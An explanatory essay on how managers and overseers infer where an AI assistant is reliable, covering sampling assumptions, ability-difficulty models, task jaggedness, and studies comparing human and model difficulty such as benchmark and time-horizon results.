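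*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) shows how much it matters how the examples were chosen. A reasoner learns that dogs and wolves produce a substance called leptine, and wonders whether the property belongs to canines, to placental mammals or to all mammals. If someone picked the two animals at random and then tested them, all three hypotheses remain equally likely. But suppose a teacher picked them from a list of leptine producers. If the list contains only the 36 canine species, the chance of drawing a wolf and then a dog is 1/36 × 1/35. If it contains 5,000 mammals, the chance is 1/5,000 × 1/4,999, which is almost 20,000 times smaller. The reasoner should now be nearly certain that only canines produce leptine.

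Only the hypothesis about all mammals fits both dogs and koalas, so the reasoner should accept it however the examples were selected. Variety should therefore matter most when someone chose the examples deliberately, because that is when similar examples count against a wide conclusion.

The same calculation applies to the office. Suppose the assistant always succeeds where it is reliable, and a sales representative draws examples at random from the list of tasks it does well. If that list contains only the three number tasks, the chance of drawing arithmetic and then algebra is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If it contains all six tasks, the chance is 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30. If the manager initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, the probability that the assistant is reliable at both kinds of work should now be only 17%. It would have stayed at 50% if the manager had picked the two tasks without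 knowing the results.

A third calculation from the representative lowers it further, to 5%, while one that the manager picked leaves it at 50%. This helps explain why people in the experiment by Medin and colleagues found the argument from three kinds of bear weaker than the argument from one. According to Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, Ransom and colleagues (2016) showed that such a drop follows from strong sampling, and that encouraging people to assume weak sampling can reverse it. So whether the manager's third calculation should raise or lower confidence in the emails depends on who chose it and why.

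Real sales demonstrations differ from a random draw in two ways. A representative wants to impress, and would probably show an email if the assistant wrote good ones, so the absence of an email is stronger evidence that it writes them badly than the calculation implies. The representative may also have made many attempts and shown only the best. A system that succeeds 30% of the time will produce at least one success in ten attempts 97% of the time, so a single success chosen this way hardly helps a viewer distinguish that system from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

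Failures that people share online have the opposite bias. A system that answers a million questions a day makes a thousand mistakes a day if it is right 99.9% of the time, and ten thousand if it is right 99% of the time. Either way, some of the mistakes will be absurd enough to share, so a shared mistake is almost no evidence of which accuracy rate the system has. But it does prove that the system can fail in that way, and it gives the manager a specific case to test.

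### Whether people allow for selection

Hayes, Navarro and colleagues tested their prediction on 184 people in the United States. Each participant saw three living things that shared an unfamiliar property and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a whole category was to have that property. The sets of three were either varied or uniform. For mammals, the varied set was dogs, rats and whales, and the uniform set was rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. The researchers matched the sets for typicality. They told half the participants that someone had chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of things with the property, and the other half that a student had found the examples by opening a book at random pages.

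Varied sets received higher average ratings than uniform ones (5.08 against 4.48). As predicted, the difference was larger among people who believed the choice was deliberate, but the others showed it too. People who believed the choice was random also generalized more overall (5.23 against 4.33), mainly because they were more willing to generalize from the uniform sets.

About 30% of the people in the deliberate condition showed little or no diversity effect. The instructions may also have exaggerated the difference between the groups. One group read that the examples illustrated the property's variety, which nearly told them what to conclude from examples that were all alike.

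A later series of experiments, reported in *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019), avoided that wording by giving mechanical reasons for the selection. In the first experiment, 100 students saw the same 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood". Some students learned that the expedition had time to sample only small birds. Others learned that it had kept only animals that tested positive for plaxium.

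Those two explanations should lead to different conclusions. If the expedition looked only at small birds, the absence of other animals from the sample is no evidence about whether they have plaxium. If it looked at every animal with plaxium, the absence of mice and lizards suggests that they don't have it. As this predicts, students given the second explanation were less willing to extend the property to other animals. When the researchers added five other animals without plaxium, the first group became much more cautious. The second group changed little, perhaps because it had already inferred that other animals lacked plaxium.

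The manager's conclusions should also depend on how the examples were collected. If the office's trial license covered only calculations, the lack of emails among the successes is uninformative. But if the manager asked the staff to send in anything the assistant had done well and received only calculations, that is evidence that the assistant is bad at writing emails.

An absence should become more informative as examples accumulate, and in the second experiment it did. The 225 online participants learned about rocks on an imaginary planet. A robot had collected only small rocks, either because its claw was small or because its plaxium-sensitive camera had happened to detect plaxium in those rocks first. After two rocks, the explanation made no clear difference to judgments about large rocks. After six, and more clearly after twelve, people who had heard about the camera doubted that large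 rocks contained plaxium.

People were less consistent in taking into account how common the missing cases were. If large rocks are rare on the planet, their absence from the sample should mean less, just as the absence of translations would mean less in an office that translates two letters a year. An experiment with 789 people found no clear sign that rarity changed how much the camera affected their conclusions, and neither did three variants of it. The researchers still conclude from the series as a whole that such information moderates the effect.

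Overseers often learn how examples were selected only after seeing them, just as an investor may admire a company's advertised funds and later discover that the company advertised only its best performers. In a study by Ransom and colleagues (2022), explanations of the selection had much less effect when people heard them after seeing the examples. But in *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024), participants used a late explanation about as readily as an early one, and when the researchers replaced one explanation with another, people based their judgments on the new one. The earlier study used unfamiliar rocks and the later one used animals, which may account for the conflict. If so, a warning that a demonstration was hand-picked might work best with tasks the overseer already understands, though nobody in these experiments judged an AI system.

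Seeing failures alongside successes may change the effect of extra examples. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) compares two similar problems. When people see members of a single category and judge whether a new item belongs, more examples make them stricter, because after a hundred small members they would expect to have seen a large one if any existed. When people see members of two categories and decide which one a new item fits, more examples of one category make them more willing to put doubtful items in it.

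An overseer who sees only successes faces the first problem, and one who sees both successes and failures faces the second. By extrapolation, many similar successes might narrow the first overseer's expectations and widen the second's.

### What easy failures and hard successes show

The hypotheses about numbers and language treat the tasks within a group as equally difficult. Someone who infers that a system can write emails because it can do algebra, which is harder, is using the ability model instead. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) formalize this model in *Human Learning about AI*. The probability of success rises with the system's ability, θ, and falls with the task's difficulty, δ. Under a third condition, success on a hard task is better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

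Models that satisfy these conditions are standard in educational testing, where they go by the name of item response theory. A common choice is the logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability exceeds difficulty and 0% as it falls short.

Suppose the assistant's ability is either 2 (high) or −1 (low), with equal probability. An easy task has difficulty −2 and a hard one has difficulty 2. The curve gives these probabilities of success:

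| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| Low ability | 73.1% | 4.7% |

Bayes's rule then gives the probability of high ability after each result. If the assistant passes the hard task, for instance, it is 0.500 / (0.500 + 0.047) = 91%. The other three results follow in the same way:

- After failing the easy task, 6%.
- After failing the hard task, 34%.
- After passing the easy task, 57%.
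- After passing the hard task, 91%.

Both kinds of system usually pass the easy task, so a pass is only weak evidence of high ability. A failure is strong evidence of low ability, because the low-ability system is about 15 times as likely to fail. On the hard task, a failure is unsurprising, but a pass is strong evidence of high ability, because the high-ability system is more than ten times as likely to pass. These results also change predictions about new tasks. Before any test, the assistant has a 27% chance of passing a new hard task. That chance rises to 46% after it passes a hard task and falls to 8% after it fails an easy one.

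The most informative results are also the less likely ones. The assistant has only a 14% chance of failing the easy task and a 27% chance of passing the hard one. A task of medium difficulty (0.5) would be informative either way, since a pass would raise the probability of high ability to 82% and a failure would lower it to 18%.

All of this concerns difficulty for the system. Overseers usually know only human difficulty, and Dreyfuss and Raux represent human projection with a weighted average:

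perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × the system's own difficulty.

The weight λ runs from 0, for someone who judges the system's difficulties correctly, to 1, for someone who simply substitutes the human ones.

Now suppose that how hard a task is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for the system. Half the tasks that people find easy have difficulty −2 for the system and half have difficulty 2, and the same is true of the tasks people find hard. A high-ability system then passes either kind of task with probability (98.2% + 50.0%) / 2 = 74.1%, and a low-ability system does so with probability 38.9%. A failure lowers the probability of high ability to 30%, and a success raises it to 66%, however hard people find the task.

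In between, human difficulty only weakly predicts difficulty for the system. In one case in the last table, three quarters of the tasks that are easy for humans are easy for the system, and three quarters of the tasks that are hard for humans are hard for it.

| Result on one task | Difficulties identical | Three-quarters agreement | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a humanly easy task | 6% | 24% | 30% |
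| Fails a humanly hard task | 34% | 33% | 30% |
| Passes a humanly easy task | 57% | 61% | 66% |
| Passes a humanly hard task | 91% | 74% | 66% |

An overseer who assumes that the difficulties are identical makes the worst mistake when the assistant fails an easy task, giving it a 6% chance of high ability when the right figure might be 24% or 30%. When the assistant succeeds at a hard task, the overseer is 91% confident that it has high ability, when 74% or 66% would be right. Even with three-quarters agreement between the difficulties, most of the difference between what easy and hard failures imply about ability disappears.

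The ability model can also be wrong for a reason unrelated to human projection. It implies that if one system is better than another at some task, it is at least as good at every task. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that whether AI systems can be ranked so consistently is largely an open question. If the assistant has separate abilities for numbers and for language, a success at hard algebra is no evidence of how well it will handle the emails, and the manager has to return to the three hypotheses about how far its reliability extends.

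### Gaps between the tasks a system has mastered

The ability model allows sharp changes between similar tasks but doesn't explain them, whereas Gans's economic model does. The simplest illustration of Gans's model is a bridge with two-meter and eight-meter spans, where the average span is 5 meters but the average weighted by distance is 6.8 meters. The full model explains where the risk on a span comes from.

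Tasks lie along a line, and each has a correct answer that is a number. The answers to neighboring tasks are usually close, but they drift apart unpredictably, following a random path called Brownian motion. The system knows the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known point to the next. For a task at distance *s* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

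*s*(*X* − *s*) / *X*.

The error is zero at either end, *X*/4 in the middle, and *X*/6 on average across the gap.

On the bridge, the average errors for the two kinds of span are therefore 0.33 and 1.33. An evaluator who weights the two kinds equally calculates an average error of 0.83, but a user whose tasks are spread evenly along the bridge will see an average of 6.8/6 = 1.13. If the largest tolerable average error, Gans's *q*, is 1, the evaluator will recommend a system that the user will regret adopting.

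A user who could see the known points would do better. With *q* still at 1, the whole short span is safe, and so are the first and last 1.17 meters of the long one. Together these make up 43% of the bridge. The system is worth using for those tasks, even though using it for everything is a mistake.

Randomly scattered points make the problem worse because the average task then falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is twice what one would calculate from the average gap. Adding points at random shrinks the errors but does not change that ratio. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures can persist while benchmark scores improve.

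In this model, similarity is a sound guide only over short distances, and a distance that is safe in one place may be too far in another. On the eight-meter span, the expected squared error is 0.88 one meter from the end and 2 in the middle. Variety is also a limited guide, because correct answers at opposite ends of the bridge do not show where the long spans are, even though they may seem to cover everything between them.

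Real tasks differ in many ways at once, and most answers are not numbers on a random path, so the model shows only how jaggedness could arise and what would follow.

### Why learning where a system is reliable takes so long

Users rarely see the gaps, so they have to find them by trial. Gans models a user who believes the AI is similarly reliable on similar tasks, and who always picks the task they are least sure about to try next. He derives a formula for the greatest uncertainty that can remain about any task after *t* trials. This maximum depends on how noisy the checks are and on how much there is to learn given which tasks the user regards as similar.

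The number of trials needed to learn where a system is reliable depends heavily on how many ways tasks can vary. For one of the rougher reliability maps covered by the formula, halving the bound on the remaining uncertainty takes about four times as many trials if tasks vary in one respect, and about 32 times as many if they vary in four. A user with one fixed template for invoices can therefore learn the system's weak points fairly quickly, while a user with open-ended requests cannot expect to.

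Gans calls this result a "speed limit on mastery", which is slightly misleading. The formula sets a ceiling on the remaining uncertainty, so it guarantees a minimum rate of learning but does not rule out faster learning. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. Gans also considers users who treat sufficiently different tasks as unrelated, so they learn nothing about one from trying the other. If tasks differ in subject, length, language and format, with three unrelated kinds of each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. The user remains as uncertain about each combination as at the start until they try a task in it.

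In high-stakes work, people tend to use a system only for tasks where they are confident that it is safe, so they get no evidence about how it performs on other tasks. Gans calls this an abstention trap. Suppose a new version of the assistant translates perfectly. A manager who stopped using the old version for translation, and who sees no connection between translations and calculations, will never find out, so the office won't benefit. Improvements close to the work the manager already delegates are easier to discover, because an unexpectedly good result in that work raises the manager's confidence in similar tasks.

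These results take as given the user's judgment of which tasks are similar, and that judgment may be wrong. In Gans's updating rule, how much a trial reduces uncertainty depends on which task the user tried, not on how well the system did. A manager who sorts tasks by subject when errors depend on length will therefore become confident as quickly as one who sorts them by length.

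## Measurements of where AI systems fail and where people do

An overseer who judges difficulty by what people find hard assumes that an AI system will fail on the same tasks that people do. Researchers can check this by giving people and AI systems the same tasks. The results depend on whether researchers compare whole subjects, tasks within a subject, or near-identical versions of one task.

The best-known early test is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave several families of language models problems in addition, anagrams, geography, science and reworking text, and rated each problem by how hard it is for people. The models failed more often on problems that people find harder, but they were not reliable even on the easiest ones. Newer models also often gave a wrong answer where older ones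 had given none. Those models are now generations out of date, so the two findings about difficulty may not hold for current ones.

### An exam of elementary tasks

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google released in November 2026, consists of 544 prompts that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that have the same logic but different names, layout or order of clauses.

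The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. From the six runs they calculated how often a single attempt succeeds, how often four attempts at one prompt all succeed, and how often four attempts at each of the four prompts in a family, 16 in all, succeed without exception. These are five of the 18 models:

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one prompt | All 16 attempts in a family |
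|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. They could solve at least one prompt in every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

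Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores for one attempt and for four attempts at the same prompt are almost equal, so if it fails a prompt once, it nearly always fails it again. An overseer who repeats a successful request to such a system therefore learns very little from the second success.

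Kelly and colleagues used the intraclass correlation to measure how much prompts in a family of close variants succeed or fail together. This correlation is 0 if two prompts from the same family are no more alike in their results than two from different families, and 1 if all the prompts in a family always share the same result. For the 12 best models, it was between 0.09 and 0.20.

An example shows how weak this is. If a model fails a proportion *p* of prompts and the intraclass correlation is *r*, then after one failure the chance that it fails another prompt in the same family is

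*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 6%, the chance of failing another prompt in the family after one failure is 15% if *r* is 0.1 and 25% if *r* is 0.2. After a success, it is about 5% either way. One failure therefore makes a failure on a close variant two and a half to four times as likely, but the model will still probably get the variant right. In most families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed on only one prompt and solved the other three every time.

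Different models often failed the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed a prompt at random. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and seldom failed the others. Reviewers had checked that the four prompts had the same logic and clear answers. Something about that variant makes it hard for AI systems in general, and careful human readers did not see it. In such a case, the ability model could hold even though human projection fails.

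### Subjects that people and models find hard

Kelly and colleagues also had four people attempt each original prompt with pen and paper, without a calculator or the internet. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic prompts (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%). The order was reversed for models, which scored 98% on the mathematical prompts and 83% on the visual ones.

The reversal also appeared in a finer comparison of 19 subcategories. The Spearman correlation between their rankings by human accuracy and by model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest subcategories.

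Agreement among people was no better at predicting which individual prompts models would get right. Models correctly answered 89% of the prompts that all four people had solved and 93% of those that one person had missed. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 prompts that all four people solved. Zhou and colleagues' finding that models are not reliable even on easy tasks therefore still holds, although the best models now make few mistakes on elementary mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right in 98.3% of the mathematical families.

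A single person answered 90.8% of the original prompts in the final exam correctly, which is below the single-attempt score of 12 of the 18 models. Nobody asked people to solve every variant four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. These results therefore don't show that people are better at these tasks.

The negative correlation needs more caution than the reliability scores, partly because the test included only prompts that had made at least one of a panel of models fail. This selection could produce some of the negative correlation. If models are very good at deduction, only an unusually convoluted deduction problem will make one of them fail, and people will get such a problem wrong too. But a model may fail to count the keys in a plain picture of overlapping keys, which people can do easily.

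People's accuracy also covers all 315 candidate prompts, while the models' accuracy covers only the 136 originals that passed the researchers' checks, so only the order of the subjects can be compared. The five models on the first panel did show the same order on all 315 candidates, but those were the models the authors had set out to defeat.

The final exam includes only prompts that at least three of the four people solved. Comparing prompts solved by three people with those solved by all four covers a very narrow range of human difficulty, so it cannot show whether tasks that most people fail are also harder for models.

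About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting. Longer reasoning helped a great deal with symbolic problems but hardly at all with visual ones. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score for all 16 attempts from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

In the office, the manager sees handling a typed invoice and handling a photograph of it as the same job. For the assistant, the photograph adds a step at which current models are relatively weak. In 40% of the exam's failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, so a similar mistake on an invoice might also be hard to notice.

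### Word puzzles that are hard for both

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) found that the Dutch word puzzles that are hard for people are largely the ones that are hard for models. It tested models on 200 puzzles, each with three clues to different senses of one word. In one puzzle, the clues describe a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog, and a lawyer. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, the drink's name, and the Dutch word for lawyer.

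Three native speakers answered each puzzle, and 54% of their answers were right. The table shows how often some of the models solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people solved them.

| Model | None of 3 people (43 puzzles) | 1 of 3 (47) | 2 of 3 (53) | All 3 (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
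| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Accuracy rises with human agreement in every row, though the pattern was less regular for some smaller models. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people failed, so an overseer who expected it to fail on those would usually have been wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol still failed more often on the puzzles that people found harder. It failed 27.5% of the puzzles that nobody solved and 4.7% of those that everybody solved. Its odds of success were about eight times as high on puzzles everybody solved as on puzzles nobody solved, and the same was true of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Accuracy improved greatly between the two models, but the link with human difficulty hardly changed.

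These comparisons are rough. A 4.7% failure rate on 57 puzzles is fewer than three puzzles. Three answers per puzzle also give only a coarse measure of how hard it is for people. If all 200 puzzles had been equally hard, chance would have put about 19 of them in the group that nobody solved.

Van Noord and Voors found that models and people both did better on puzzles whose answer was a common word in Dutch news (correlations of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people), and on puzzles whose answer had a Wikipedia page listing many senses. This makes sense because both learn words by encountering them, and both encounter rare words less often.

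Two differences between the studies may explain why they disagree. Nobody chose the Dutch puzzles for being hard for a model, so they avoid the selection problem in Humanity's First Exam. The puzzles are also all of one kind and depend on vocabulary, whereas the exam's reversal is mainly between subjects, with pictures at one end and symbols at the other. Human difficulty may well be a useful way to rank tasks within some subjects but a misleading guide to which subject a system is weak in. In the office, an overseer could reasonably expect a letter full of rare legal terms to be harder for the assistant to translate than a routine one, but could not use the same reasoning to tell whether the assistant finds translation harder than algebra.

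### How long a task takes people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human time, at which a system succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

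A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours, because AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Horizons rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, according to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026). METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

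How steeply success falls as tasks get longer matters more to an overseer than how fast the horizon grows. Mineault and colleagues compare the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time with the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, which is its horizon. Since GPT-4, that ratio has been about 0.2, so a system that completes half of ten-hour tasks completes 80% of two-hour ones. If success follows the type of curve METR uses, a system would have about a 12% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its horizon.

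People's success falls off more gradually. Their ratio is 0.04, so people who complete half of ten-hour tasks complete 80% of 24-minute ones. Suppose each step of a task has a 99% chance of success and one error fails the whole task. The chance of finishing is then 80% after 22 steps and 50% after 69, a ratio of about 0.32. Current systems' success falls off more gradually than this, and people's more gradually still, perhaps because they notice their mistakes and recover from them. An overseer who has watched an assistant do short tasks well, and who expects its success to fall with length as slowly as a colleague's, will overestimate it on long ones.

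The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI much less well over some ranges than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the systems' successes and failures, then compared it with the time the task takes people. The two were strongly related overall, but difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there could be similar ranges among longer tasks.

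Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI system. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its predicted chance of success on these tasks was therefore near 50%, but its actual chance on most of them was close to 0% or 100%. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across systems. If human time determined the chance of success and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

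The human times are uncertain. METR usually averages a few successful attempts, and for 29% of the tasks it relies on an expert's estimate. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single system's horizon.

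### Time as a guide to other kinds of work

Outside software, the time a task takes a person predicts much less about whether an AI system will succeed at it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. On average, people with experience of the job thought a manager would accept the output without edits in 60% of cases.

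AI systems were only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task that takes people ten times as long. At that rate, their success rate would be about 13 points lower on a ten-hour task than on a six-minute one. About half of the job families showed no statistically significant decline. Average success varied more by subject, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

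Some of the difference from METR's results may come from how time and success were measured. The raters estimated the human times themselves, and they may have had different standards for acceptable work. Either would make a real relationship between time and success harder to detect. But these tasks are also much closer to those in the manager's office than METR's are, and Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself found that human time predicts success poorly in video understanding.

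METR also cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which depends on other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Overseers who read that a model can do week-long tasks should therefore not expect it to complete a week of ordinary office work.

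### Whether one general ability explains the scores

The results so far mostly concern human projection. A separate claim in the ability model is that a system that is better at one kind of task is better at the others too. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. If a single quantity explains most of the pattern, they call it a general factor, as in research on human intelligence.

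Language models show something like a general factor of ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation among models on a set of standard benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension, and core language modeling) fitted better than one. Both analyses used models that are now old. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a current measure that Nguyen and Fithian describe, combines many benchmarks into one number for each system, which would make little sense unless the scores largely moved together.

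Even a very strong general factor would be of limited use to the manager, because it describes differences between systems, and the manager has one system and many tasks. Suppose that every AI system is much worse at translation than at algebra, and that better systems are better at both. Scores on the two tasks would be almost perfectly correlated across systems, but success at algebra would still be poor evidence that a particular system can translate. To make that inference, the manager would need to know how hard each task is for AI systems.

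Mixing old and new systems also makes a general factor look stronger. A recent large model, whatever its weak spots, beats a small one from three years ago at nearly everything. The ranking of systems of similar quality can change with the subject. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Luna got all 16 attempts right in 52% of the reasoning and language families, against 17% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In mathematics, Flash-Lite was ahead by 47% to 30%. There were only 18 reasoning and language families, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but under a strict ability model the ranking would never change.

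Nguyen and Fithian's analysis assumes that one ability for each system and one difficulty for each task are enough, so it cannot settle whether they are. On the best reading of the evidence, this ability model is a fair approximation for choosing between a strong system and a weak one, but a poor one for deciding which tasks to give a system already in use.

### Which human cues remain useful

An overseer who has not seen a system's record on a new task can still consider the task's duration, subject, wording and apparent difficulty, though some of these cues are better than others.

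| Cue | Value as a predictor of AI success |
|---|---|
| Human time | Good over wide ranges in software work, such as 20 minutes against 20 hours. Weak for small differences and for most text-based office work. |
| Subject | Useful if the overseer knows how AI systems do in that subject. Misleading if the overseer ranks subjects by how hard people find them. |
| Wording | A weak guide. A system that fails one version will usually solve a close variant. |
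| Apparent ease | Some value within one kind of task, such as vocabulary puzzles. No guarantee of success on any single easy task. |

A request that closely resembles a famous one can mislead a model. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A contract that follows a standard form except for one unusual clause might cause the same mistake, though the exam did not test contracts.

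Whether a program could check the answer may be a more useful cue than any of these, though it has little to do with how hard people find the task. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier to do in mathematics and coding than in work where success is vague or slow to appear. METR's November update included some tasks of the vaguer kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and both are far from office work. But the manager's three successes were all on tasks a program could check, unlike the emails.

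## Experiments in which people see one AI answer and predict another

Several experiments have put people in a simpler version of the office manager's position. Each participant learns whether an AI system got one question right and then estimates the chance that it will get a different question right. Because participants see only one example before each judgment, these experiments can test the effects of similarity and difficulty but not of variety.

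### A survey of belief changes

The largest of these studies, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), collected 18,972 judgments about language models. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. One covers school, university and professional subjects such as mathematics, literature and law. The other consists of reasoning puzzles and similar tasks that its designers expected to be hard for language models.

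Each judgment had three steps. A participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw a different question and the model's answer to it, and could revise the first estimate. The survey didn't name the model. The result of each judgment is a difference:

change in belief = estimate after seeing the other answer − estimate before.

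The first estimate is essential because only the difference between the two estimates shows whether the example changed someone's prediction. Someone who gives a model a 90% chance of answering a spelling question correctly after seeing it solve an equation may have learned something from the equation, or may already have thought that spelling is easy for computers.

Vafa and colleagues call the rule by which people change their beliefs about a model after seeing its answer the "human generalization function". Its inputs are the question a person has seen, the model's answer and a new question, and its output is the person's belief about whether the model will answer the new question correctly. They argue that a model is easier to use well if this function leads people to correct beliefs about it.

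In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one question did not change people's expectations about the other for most pairs. For example, people who saw a model answer a question about a television comedy had no reason to revise their opinion of its arithmetic. A survey using random pairs would therefore have spent most of its budget on pairs of unrelated questions.

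The researchers used an adaptive search to find more informative pairs. They ran the survey in seven stages, and after each one they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of BERT's predictions and the rest from outside it, in case BERT had missed something. The share of pairs that changed beliefs rose over the survey.

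Because of this search, the data are good for comparing one kind of pair with another, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often an ordinary example changes an ordinary user's mind. The pilot, in which examples seldom changed people's minds, is a better guide to that.

### Which answers change people's minds

In the survey, wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones, and the trained BERT model predicted the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues applied the model to 10,000 random pairs of questions. On average, it gave a 0.46 probability that a person would change their estimate after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because the model was trained on a survey with many pairs that change beliefs.

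Reacting more to failures isn't necessarily a bias, because people who think highly of a system should learn more from its mistakes. Before seeing an answer, a consistent person's expected change in belief is zero, since otherwise they should have changed their belief already. If they expect a right answer with 80% probability, the drop after a wrong answer must be four times as large as the rise after a right one (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The survey results show how often people changed their estimates but not by how much, so they don't show whether people reacted by the right amount.

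To see what else affects these changes, the researchers tried to predict them for 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that changed beliefs than to a random pair that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

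| Information the predictor uses | All pairs | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was right | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus whether both questions come from the same task | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| The full text of both questions (BERT) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

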